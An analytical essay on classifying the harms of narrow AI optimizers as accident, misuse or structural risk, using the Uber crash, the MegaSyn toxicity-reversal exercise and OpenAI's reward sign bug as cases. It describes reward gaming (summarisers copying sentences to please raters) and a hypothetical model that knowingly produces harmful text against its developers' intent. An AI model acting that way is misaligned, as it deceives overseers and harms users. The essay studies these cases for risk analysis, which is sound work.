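# Accident, misuse and structural risk: classifying the harms of narrow AI optimizers

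## The three categories and what counts as a narrow optimizer

Researchers and policy analysts sort the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) into three categories: accident, misuse and structural risk. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way its makers and users did not intend. Misuse is harm from people who use a system unethically, most clearly when they mean to do harm. A structural risk arises from incentives or from interactions among many actors, so changing one actor would barely lower it. By the early 2020s these categories were familiar enough that *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a study of the European Union's AI law, could name them as the risks organisations have to manage without justifying the list.

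The three categories are easiest to apply when a person has clearly misused an AI system or the system has clearly failed, as when a forger makes a fake video or a driverless car hits a wall. For many AI systems, called narrow optimizers, it is not obvious which category their harms belong in. These systems propose a molecule, score a patient or rank a list of posts, and then a person or another program acts on the output. When harm follows, the software may have done exactly what its makers told it to do, and the person who used the output may have meant well.

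### What makes a tool a narrow optimizer

A narrow optimizer is a system that searches for, predicts or ranks options in one domain by a score that people gave it. A route planner will do as an everyday example. The traveller enters a start and a destination. The planner has a map on which every stretch of road carries an estimated travel time. It adds up the times along the possible routes and returns the route with the smallest total:

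$$r^* = \underset{r \in R}{\operatorname{arg\,min}} \sum_{e \in r} t_e$$

Here $R$ is the set of routes from start to destination, $e$ is a stretch of road on the route, and $t_e$ is the estimated time for that stretch. The planner finds $r^*$. People decided which routes belong in $R$ and that the sum should count minutes.

Using a narrow optimizer involves three roles. Somebody sets the target, which is the quantity the optimizer has to raise, lower or predict. The firm behind the route planner chose travel time. If it had chosen distance, fuel or the fewest trips past a school, the same search would return different routes. The optimizer then searches or predicts, and somebody acts on the result, in this case the driver. One party can hold more than one role. The target is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the target-setter cares about. Travel time, for example,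 is a proxy for a good journey, but a poor one on a cliff road in fog.

The planner is also non-agentic, meaning it has no goals about the world and takes no actions in it. If the driver ignores the route, the planner computes another one from the new position and does not try to change the driver's mind.

Narrow and non-agentic are separate properties that are easily confused. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats self-driving cars as narrow agents because they take actions within a single domain. It recommends limiting such systems' "affordances", the actions available to them, to that domain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) holds that a system could in theory be highly capable without being agentic, though it expects economic pressure to cut humans out of the loop and so push systems toward autonomy.

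That pressure bears on the third role. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends that designers keep planning apart from acting, because a badly chosen objective yields a bad answer when a system only writes text and an external effect when the system controls tools. It may be fine for a system to propose a plan, or to simulate the consequences, where it would be wrong to carry the plan out. Now suppose a delivery firm feeds its planner's routes straight into driverless vans. The search code has not changed by a single line, yet nobody stands between the output and the road any more. (Whether the firm, the planner and the vans together make up an agent depends on which test for agency one applies.)

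### Accident, misuse and the longer causal chain

The third category comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who worked with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They thought the field had been too quick to settle on two kinds of risk, misuse and accidents. In their account, misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when the motives are malicious, as with fake video made for political disruption or drones used as mobile bombs. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a collision after a car's software misreads its surroundings. People who worry about misuse discuss who should have access to a technology and what researchers should publish, while people who worry about accidents try to make systems easier to understand and harder to break.

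Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the accident and misuse categories look only at the last step of a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Policy then concentrates on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer, as in their example of the European railways before the First World War. Nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on a war that few had wanted.

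They see structure working in two directions. First, AI can change the situation people face. For instance, better data collection and processing might let one state track another's missile submarines, which would make the second state's ability to retaliate less secure and give both a reason to strike early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Second, existing pressures shape how people build and use AI, so a harm that looks like a plain accident may have begun with competition or somebody's career worries.

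They use a counterfactual to separate structural risk from accident and misuse. The misuse perspective imagines changing one malicious person's motives or access, and the accident perspective imagines a more patient or more competent engineer. In both cases, changing that one person would significantly reduce the chance of harm. The structural perspective starts from situations where such a change would not. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving.

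Under the single-actor test, a harm is more likely to be an accident or misuse if it would have been avoided had one person, firm or system behaved differently. Otherwise, it is more likely to be structural.

The test is whether one actor could prevent the harm by acting differently, and it is hard to apply because the answer depends on which actors count. Suppose route planners send so much traffic down a residential street that the people who live there cannot cross it. One driver who stays away makes no difference, so the answer is no if only drivers count. But if every driver uses the same company's planner and the company counts, the answer is yes, because it could take the street off its map. If six companies compete on minutes saved, the answer is no again, because a company that spares the street loses customers and the other five keep the street full.

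A second ambiguity is whether we are classifying a particular harm or a level of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the level of risk. For example, if one skier had stayed at home, an avalanche might not have happened that day, but the slope would have been just as steep for the next skier.

### The Uber crash of 2018

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test vehicle was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat, when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Commentators first blamed brittle computer vision, which would make the crash an accident in the ordinary technical sense. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the vehicle had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had disabled it. The engineers feared that an oversensitive emergency brake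 would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

Nine months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which complicates this account. Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

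"Switched off the emergency brake" also covers two separate decisions. First, Uber disengaged Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Second, Uber designed its system to hold back braking for one second after recognising an emergency, to guard against false alarms. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, leaving the rest to the operator. The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down toward where she kept her phone, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

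Uber told investigators that, to reduce erratic vehicle behaviour, it disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, as Fox Business reported in *Uber Arizona fatality*. That does not contradict Zwetsloot and Dafoe, since a car that brakes erratically looks bad beside its rivals. But the reasons Uber gave were technical, and the claim of a competitive motive depends on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the pressures inside the company.

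By the single-actor test, more than one actor could probably have prevented this death single-handedly. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Federal investigators also concluded that Volvo's own system would probably have prevented the death had Uber left it on, according to The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test*. On that reading, the field's best-known example of structural risk fails the test for structural risk. But a different engineer in the same job, with the same rivals and the same nervous chief executive, might well have turned the brake off too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe need only this weaker claim, which is plausible, though the investigation of one crash could not establish it.

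The car was not a narrow optimizer in the sense above, because it steered and braked. But it still shows how people set a target. People at Uber decided how many missed emergencies they would risk to avoid a false alarm, and the software applied their decision.

### Structure as a perspective

If one crash can be an accident and have structural causes, then perhaps the three categories were never separate boxes. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post that draws closely on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, argue for this view. They treat structure first and foremost as a perspective that one can take on any risk, by asking which incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. They go through the Uber crash as an example, calling it a risk with structural causes that one could also describe as an accident.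 (They write that the crash killed "the passenger". It killed the pedestrian, and the operator was unhurt.)

It therefore no longer makes sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it. Clarke and Whittlestone allow a looser category for risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided that its users acknowledge that its boundaries are vague. In the comments, the post's author doubts that the classification is useful at all, arguing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and that nobody can say clearly what it means for a harm to be "mostly" one of them.

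This seems right about the Uber crash, but a perspective that fits every risk cannot distinguish one risk from another, whereas the single-actor test can give a yes or a no. However, the test treats a firm as one actor, so it misses the structure inside the firm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI organisations may drift toward failure without negligence or malice, and that they can do so while completing every safety procedure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the study of industrial and technological disasters to AI, also traces risk to how the parts of a system fit together, and it prefers designs that remove hazards to designs that control them. Both papers describe pressures that one would look for inside Uber, at a level the test does not examine.

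### Sorting by who has the bad intent

Google DeepMind's scheme keeps the boxes, loosely, and adds one. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, wrote with artificial general intelligence in mind, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. They name four areas and choose them so that each calls for its own kind of remedy:

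- **Misuse:** the user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would lead there.
- **Structural risks:** the harm arises among several people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

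The last of these is defined by the single-actor test, which is unsurprising because Dafoe is a co-author. Shah and colleagues add that the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

The word "knowingly" is important for narrow optimizers. A route planner that sends a car into a flooded ford does not know, in any ordinary sense, that the ford is flooded or that water harms cars. If the user meant no harm either, the harm is neither misuse nor misalignment, so it must fall under mistakes or structural risks. Shah and colleagues leave both areas out of scope because they think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes unlikely, and that structural risks need norms and institutions that a developer cannot supply alone.

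Their longer definition makes this result less clear, because it counts a system as "knowing" whatever its training put into it. Harm is misalignment if it comes from an "intrinsic" reason that the designers would not endorse, such as faulty training data or a faulty reward function. Their first example is a decision-support tool that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. Such a tool is misaligned with its designers under this definition even if it has no goals. Mistakes are cases where the reason lies outside the system, as when an AI jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The planner therefore made a mistake if the ford flooded an hour ago, but it is misaligned with its makers if they trained it on data that wrongly treats fords as bridges.

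Both versions define misalignment relative to what the developer intended. If a developer gives a tool a harmful target and is pleased with the output, the harm counts as neither misalignment nor misuse, because nobody went against the developer's intent. This gap matters little for a company that wants to keep its own model under control, but it matters a good deal for tools whose owners choose the target.

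Shah and colleagues also define structural harm in two ways that can conflict. They say elsewhere that its causes play out over a long enough time that people would in principle have plenty of time to respond. A harm that many systems produce together within minutes would meet their first definition but not this one.

### Sorting by the creators' accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale AI risks, put the AI's own state of mind aside and ask about the people who created it. They wanted a scheme with no gaps, so they borrowed the form of a fault tree, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. It starts from the condition that AI technology has brought about harm on the scale of a society, and then asks up to five yes-or-no questions:

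1. Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. If so, did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. If they did, did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
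4. If they did, did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. If they did, were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

Several of the invented stories for the types involve narrow tools. For Type 1, scientists release a program that predicts things about people from public information. Employers use it to screen out applicants it rates as likely to be arrested, and some of those applicants stay unemployed and turn to theft. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and the arrests feed back into its predictions. For Type 2, a company generates artificial hate speech to test its moderation software, and the collection leaks. For Type 3, an email assistant learns from users' clicks, and because users click more when it makes them nervous, it gradually makes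 a large part of the population distrust each other. For Type 4, a company learns from automated testing that it gains users by causing problems that only its product solves. Employees complain, but the company carries on because the strategy is profitable.

The tree can classify the same harm, crowded residential streets across a country, in three ways. It is Type 1 if six competing planners cause it and no one is accountable, Type 3 if one dominant company causes it while expecting to improve traffic, and Type 4 if that company's staff had warned it and it carried on. The type depends on how many creators there were and what they expected. Type 1 therefore roughly corresponds to structural risk, while Types 3 and 4 divide what many people would call an accident according to whether anyone foresaw the harm. This division is the tree's main advantage over the three categories.

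For narrow optimizers, the tree's weakness is the word "creators". One firm may write the search software, a second may choose the target, and a third may act on the output, and it is unclear whose expectations count. Critch and Russell classify delivery-drone software repurposed to carry explosives as criminal weaponization, although the software's original creators intended no harm. That works only if the person who repurposes a tool counts as one of its creators; otherwise the case would fall under unexpected impact. Critch and Russell also remark that a scheme can be exhaustive but useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

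### Degrees of intent

A much larger survey, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), also has trouble separating causes. It collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classified those described in enough detail by the entity causing the risk, intent and timing. It attributed 42 percent to a decision or action by an AI system and about 38 percent to one by humans. The remaining fifth went into an "other" category for interactions between the two and for unclear cases. On intent, 35 percent were intentional, 35 percent were unintentional and the rest were unspecified. These figures measure how often frameworks mention a kind of risk, not how often the harm happens. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that assigning a risk to a human or to an AI is a simplification, because many risks come from the two together. A clear example is a person using a tool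 that takes no actions to do a search they could not do unaided.

Their definition of "intentional" is worth a second look. It covers any *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, so a side effect that somebody saw coming and did not want counts as intentional. In everyday speech most people would hesitate. A finer scale helps here, and a commenter under Clarke and Whittlestone's post offers one, borrowed from law. It is an informal summary and no substitute for any country's statutes, but its five levels are clear enough to use. Take the planner company and the residential street once more:

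1. **Intent.** The company wants the street jammed, perhaps to punish a town that fined it.
2. **Known side effect** (lawyers' "oblique intent"). It does not want the jam, but it knows the jam will come and goes ahead for the minutes saved.
3. **Recklessness.** It knows there is a chance of a jam and takes the chance.
4. **Negligence.** It never considered the street, and it should have.
5. **Pure accident.** Nobody could have expected the company to know, because a bridge elsewhere collapsed ten minutes ago.

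"Misuse" fits the top of this scale and "accident" fits the bottom, but both words fit the three levels in between badly. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) takes up the separate dispute over whether a harm that someone foresaw can be an accident at all. The scale grades what a person knew and wanted, so it has to be applied to each person separately and cannot be applied to the planner itself. The engineer who chose to minimise minutes may be negligent while the manager who read the complaints is reckless.

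### Four questions for any case

Between them, these schemes leave four questions to put to any harm that involves a narrow optimizer.

1. **Who set the target?** The answer should name a person or an organisation, and say whether the target was what they cared about or a proxy for it.
2. **What did the optimizer do?** It may have searched, predicted or ranked just as its makers specified, or it may have malfunctioned. It also matters who or what acted on the output.
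3. **Who wanted the harm, or foresaw it?** Each person involved gets a place on the scale from intent to pure accident.
4. **What does the single-actor test say?** One has to name the actor whose behaviour changes, and say whether the change would have prevented only this harm or would also have lowered the risk of the next one.

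## A reversed objective, once on purpose and once by mistake

The terms "accident" and "misuse" depend on what people intended, so two optimizers that behave alike can fall under different terms. Two documented events illustrate this. A drug-discovery company deliberately set its software to look for poisonous molecules instead of safe ones, and a programming error at OpenAI caused a language model meant to write cheerful prose to write only sexually explicit text. In both cases, the software kept looking for the highest score after people had reversed part of what the score rewarded.

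### The drug company's exercise

Every two years, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference on new science that might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. In 2020 it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how AI drug-discovery software might be misused, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The company looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, and its scientists had never considered misuse. They called themselves naive in a 2022 commentary by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduces the commentary's opening and describes how it came to be published.

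The company already had a molecule generator called MegaSyn, which proposes molecules and scores them on their predicted properties. Predicted toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score, but for the talk the team made it raise the score. In under six hours the software returned 40,000 candidates that met the team's threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. Urbina found it surreal how closely this resembled a normal working day: "It wasn't any different from something we had done before."

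Nobody synthesised any of the molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Urbina and Ekins wondered whether running the program had itself crossed an ethical line, and they decided not to narrow the list further or test anything on it. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they could demonstrate a potential threat.

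The figure of 40,000 therefore counts predictions. In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) note that the exercise showed that people can easily redirect a generator built for medicine and that the redirected search produces many candidates, but not that any particular molecule on the list is toxic. The top of such a list is also generally suspect, because a search for the highest predicted score will find the molecules the predictor is most wrong about along with those that really are extreme.

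Other critics doubted how much an attacker would gain. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, pointed out that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already had enough such weapons. Both objections may well be right, but neither changes the narrower finding that MegaSyn needed no new ability to search for harmful molecules.

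### OpenAI's reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI researchers used human judgements to train language models on four tasks. One task was to continue a passage of fiction in a positive, happy tone. Paid raters looked at four possible continuations and picked the most positive. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, so that it could score any continuation without a person reading it. Finally, they tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step toward outputs that score higher. The narrow optimizer here is the training procedure, and its output is the tuned model.

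A high score does not guarantee readable text. When the researchers tuned a model against an automatic judge of positivity and nothing else, it produced the same nonsense whatever the passage, with "easily" three times in a row, and the judge rated this 99.97 percent positive. So they subtracted a penalty for straying from ordinary text:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

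Here $x$ is the passage, $y$ is the continuation and $r$ is the reward model's score. The original language model would write $y$ after $x$ with probability $\rho(y \mid x)$, and the model in training would do so with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The fraction is large when the tuned model favours something the original would hardly ever write, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this. With both the score and the penalty in the objective, 5,000 comparisons were enough for raters to prefer the tuned model's positive text to the original's 88 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

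Then somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of $R$ would also reverse the penalty, so the model would gain by straying from ordinary text and would end up writing gibberish. But Ziegler and colleagues report that the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well. Their account is brief, and the reading that fits the outcome is that the penalty changed sign twice and came out the right way round, while the score changed sign only once:

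$$R_{\text{bug}}(x,y) = -r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The training procedure was now looking for the lowest-rated text that still read like ordinary English.

Three invented sentences show the difference. Suppose a passage ends as a woman meets a man at a station, and the model has to write the next sentence. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each sentence's penalty $p$ be the penalty a model would receive if it always wrote that sentence. Then $p$ is small for sentences the original model might plausibly write and large for gibberish.

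| Sentence | Score $r$ | Penalty $p$ | As intended: $r - p$ | Everything reversed: $-r + p$ | The actual bug: $-r - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She laughed and took his arm. | 3 | 1 | **2** | −2 | −4 |
| She swore at him and spat. | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Arm the of laughed seven he. | 0 | 8 | −8 | **8** | −8 |

The intended objective ranks the friendly sentence first and the gibberish last. Reversing every sign would rank the gibberish first. The actual bug ranks the abusive sentence first and keeps the gibberish last.

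How bad the text became depended on the instructions given to raters. Ziegler and colleagues had told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude. This sensible rule put explicit text at the bottom of the scale, so reversing the score gave it the highest reward. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it started from, and OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output". Without that rule, the same bug might have produced text that was only gloomy.

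The researchers were asleep, so nobody stopped the run, and they noticed the problem only when training had finished. An alarm on the training score would probably not have helped, since the score would have risen as usual. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would let any rater stop training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop an assembly line. This would work only if raters saw the text while the model was still training. In part of the project they did, and their answers typically came back in about half an hour. But they could answer only by choosing the best of four continuations, so a rater who saw four obscene ones had no way to stop the run.

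### The same search in two categories

The search worked in both cases. One part of the score had changed direction, the rest still applied, and the software returned what ranked highest. Stańczak and Niazi describe generative design methods in general as "indifferent to the sign of the objective". If the software did the same kind of thing both times, the two events seem to differ in kind because of the people involved. OpenAI's was an accident, because nobody there wanted or expected obscene text, whereas reversing a drug generator on purpose looks like misuse, or at least a rehearsal for it.

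One way to test this is to swap the intentions while keeping the list of poisons and the language model the same. If a programmer at the drug company had reversed the score by mistake and found 40,000 poisons on the server the next morning, that would be an accident. It would be misuse if an engineer at OpenAI had deliberately flipped the sign to flood a rival's website with obscenities.

The category can also change when the intentions stay the same but the machine differs. If OpenAI's researchers made the same slip, but the system in training understood the mistake and wrote the obscenities anyway, this would count as misalignment under Google DeepMind's scheme, because the system would be knowingly acting against its developers' intent. So people's intent determines the category only when the machine has no intent or understanding of its own. Both of these tools meet that condition, but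 a more capable agent might not.

Classifying harms by intent also groups together accidents that need different fixes. In the same project, OpenAI's researchers trained models to summarise articles, this time without a sign error. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, and checking whether a summary copies the article is a quick way to check that it is accurate. The models learned to copy whole sentences. Raters preferred their summaries of news articles to the human-written ones 84 percent of the time, although the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. Nobody intended this, so a classification by intent puts it with the sign error. But proofreading the code, which could have caught the sign error, would not have prevented the copying, because the fault was in using raters' judgements as a proxy for the quality of a summary.

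### When the purpose is to warn

The exercise by Urbina's team was neither an accident nor misuse. It was not an accident because the software did what the team asked, even if the result startled them. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes. The team reversed the score intentionally, but did so to give a warning. The paper nonetheless makes the exercise the first of its three case studies of misuse. It belongs there as evidence of what a malicious person could attempt, just as a security firm's test break-in shows what a burglar could do.

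Urbina's team and a poisoner would both have reversed the score on purpose, so that intention is not enough to tell them apart. They differ in what they wanted the list for, which is hard to judge from the software's records alone because the list doesn't show it.

Publishing the exercise raised a separate question about how later readers might use it. The authors withheld details, and Spiez Laboratory approved the text before they submitted it. The editor and reviewers then cut more, Ekins recalls, and after five months the journal accidentally released the piece before telling the authors. Publication led to a White House briefing, a phone call from the FBI and approaches from companies with business ideas, and Ekins still asks whether it should have happened.

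If a reader copied the exercise to make a weapon, that would be misuse by the reader. But the researchers knowingly took that risk, which counts as recklessness on the five-level scale of intent borrowed from law. The scale leaves out whether the risk was worth taking, so the label seems too harsh for people who took precautions and hoped to prompt safeguards.

The single-actor test gives two results here, as it did for the avalanche. If the company had declined the invitation, this list would not exist. But similar software was freely available, so the risk of someone running such a search would have been about the same.

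Microsoft researchers later took a middle course between publishing and withholding. They had studied whether AI tools could disguise dangerous genetic sequences so that DNA suppliers' screening would miss them, and they judged that some of their materials could help someone do it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes how Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation arranged tiered access to those materials, so that what readers can get depends on who they are.

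### Restrictions that work whatever the intent

Most proposals since 2022 have been aimed at malicious users. Urbina and colleagues recommended a waiting list that checks users' credentials, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and access through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests to a model without having a copy of it. Anderljung and Hazell add a filter that blocks molecules above some level of predicted toxicity, an approval process for researchers who need them for countermeasures, and a log of who generated what. To decide whether a restriction is worth its costs, they multiply two ratios:

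$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{misuses}}{\text{uses}} \cdot \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{value per use}}}_{\text{value ratio}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{false positives}} \cdot \frac{\text{effect on misuses}}{\text{effect on uses}}}_{\text{targetedness ratio}}$$

The value ratio compares the harm and benefits at stake, and the targetedness ratio measures how well the restriction hits misuse and spares ordinary use. Positives are expressed as percentages, and a false positive is a legitimate use that the restriction flags. Suppose there is one malicious search for every 10,000 ordinary ones, and it does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary search does good. The value ratio is then 0.1, so the restriction does more good than harm only if it flags misuse at more than ten times the rate it flags legitimate use.

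This calculation does not properly account for an honest chemist who reverses a sign by mistake. The chemist is not misusing anything, so catching the error would count as a false positive and lower the filter's score, even though the filter prevented an accident. Anderljung and Hazell set out to deal only with misuse, so this is not a mistake on their part, but anyone who uses their formula to choose safeguards will undervalue those that also catch accidental errors.

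Checking who the user is does not help with mistakes either. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that keyword filters and output screening work poorly for biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do. It proposes three tiers of "know your customer" checks, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules. Such checks might well stop a stranger with bad intentions, but they are meant to approve users like Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and OpenAI's researchers were not customers because they were working on their own model.

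Hosting a tool helps here because the operator can monitor both what it produces and who is asking. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, sort biological AI tools into four risk levels and would openly release only those at the lowest. At the higher levels, they would accept looser checks on users who go through an API, since the developer can then monitor use and keep any built-in guardrails in place. Once a developer releases a whole model, skilled users can remove the guardrails, and nobody can recall the copies. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had already explained that such tools are hard to contain because many are small enough that limits on computing power have little effect, and much of the development is decentralised and non-commercial.

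Restricting data can reduce one kind of harm while increasing another. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) found that a model can still extrapolate to sensitive entries left out of a chemical data set, but that adding random error to those entries worsens its predictions there. Their chemical experiment used lipophilicity, roughly how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. They also point out that chemists need accurate toxicity predictors to avoid making something harmful by accident. A predictor made deliberately bad at recognising the worst poisons would hinder a poisoner, but it would also fail to warn a chemist who was about to make one unintentionally.

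The checks that depend least on intent come between the design and the physical product. Anderljung and Hazell think screening by companies that synthesise chemicals to order probably matters more than restricting the AI. Governments have begun to require similar screening for DNA and RNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how US screening went from voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action, with parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand.

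The latest US step came on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a national screening policy that a 2025 executive order had called for. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up the chain. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Dangerous sequences go through the same screening whether someone orders them by mistake or with malicious intent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which will verify the screeners, accordingly refers to "unintentional or deliberate misuse" in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*.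 "Unintentional misuse" is a contradiction under Anderljung and Hazell's definition, but the phrase suits a screening process that doesn't consider motive.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and does not bind privately funded laboratories, although two bills in Congress would widen its coverage. It also covers only nucleic acids, so it would not apply to orders for the small molecules that MegaSyn proposes. For those, Urbina and colleagues warned in 2022 that there were few if any checks to prevent the synthesis of new, extremely toxic agents. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's duties on biological risk fall on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A specialised molecule generator would not ordinarily be one of those models.

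In August 2026, GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argued that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to biosafety, the management of accidents and errors, because AI is bringing more people and more ambitious experiments into biology. It adds that many measures reduce both accidents and misuse. Tracking dangerous materials makes them harder to steal and keeps them away from untrained people. Reporting near misses mostly prevents accidents, but it can also expose work that breaks the rules. The agenda pays particular attention to hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and newcomers, whose intent is benign or ambiguous, so sorting them by motive would achieve little. It presents biosafety as a foundation and still calls for targeted defences against deliberate catastrophe.

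Two of its four priorities would apply directly to cases like these. One is to make biosafety certification a condition of access to high-risk models, which would test whether users are careful as well as legitimate. The other is to set stop conditions for automated laboratories, under which an experiment halts until somebody has reviewed it. Stop conditions are similar to the cord that Ziegler and colleagues wished their raters had had, since they can halt the work before anyone knows why it went wrong. But somebody has to decide in advance which results should trigger a halt.

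## A useful design that nobody thought to check for dangerous uses

The drug company's scientists could withhold their list of molecules because they knew it was dangerous. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a 2020 thought experiment by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, nobody realises that a useful design is dangerous. A person asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to OpenAI's GPT language models, to design a fusion power generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The person builds it, finds that it works as promised and puts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power.

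Anyone who has the generator's design can easily turn it into a bomb. Asking GPT-N would have revealed this, but the user never thought to ask. With the generator in wide use, people will eventually work it out, and then anyone will be able to build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

A commenter on the post suggests why a text predictor might leave out the danger. Such a model predicts what a human author would write next. Suppose 99 percent of the people able to invent an easily weaponised reactor would see the danger and keep quiet. Every genuine article that begins "To make a fusion reactor" would then come from the 1 percent who missed it, so a model predicting the rest of the article would reproduce their oversight along with their design.

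GPT-N is only loosely a narrow optimizer, because it predicts text on every subject. But it is non-agentic, since it returns a design and stops. A program that designed only reactors would fit the story almost as well, but it could not have answered a question about bombs.

### What each label captures

"Accident" describes what happened to the first user, who meant well and would have been horrified. It does not describe the behaviour of GPT-N, which did what the user asked. On the five-level scale of intent, the user falls somewhere between negligence and pure accident, depending on whether a reasonable person would have thought of bombs. (With fusion, many people would. The story works better for a technology without the hydrogen bomb in its history.)

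The bomb-maker misuses the generator design but may never have used GPT-N. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse concerns a user who gets the system to cause harm, so it doesn't cover this person.

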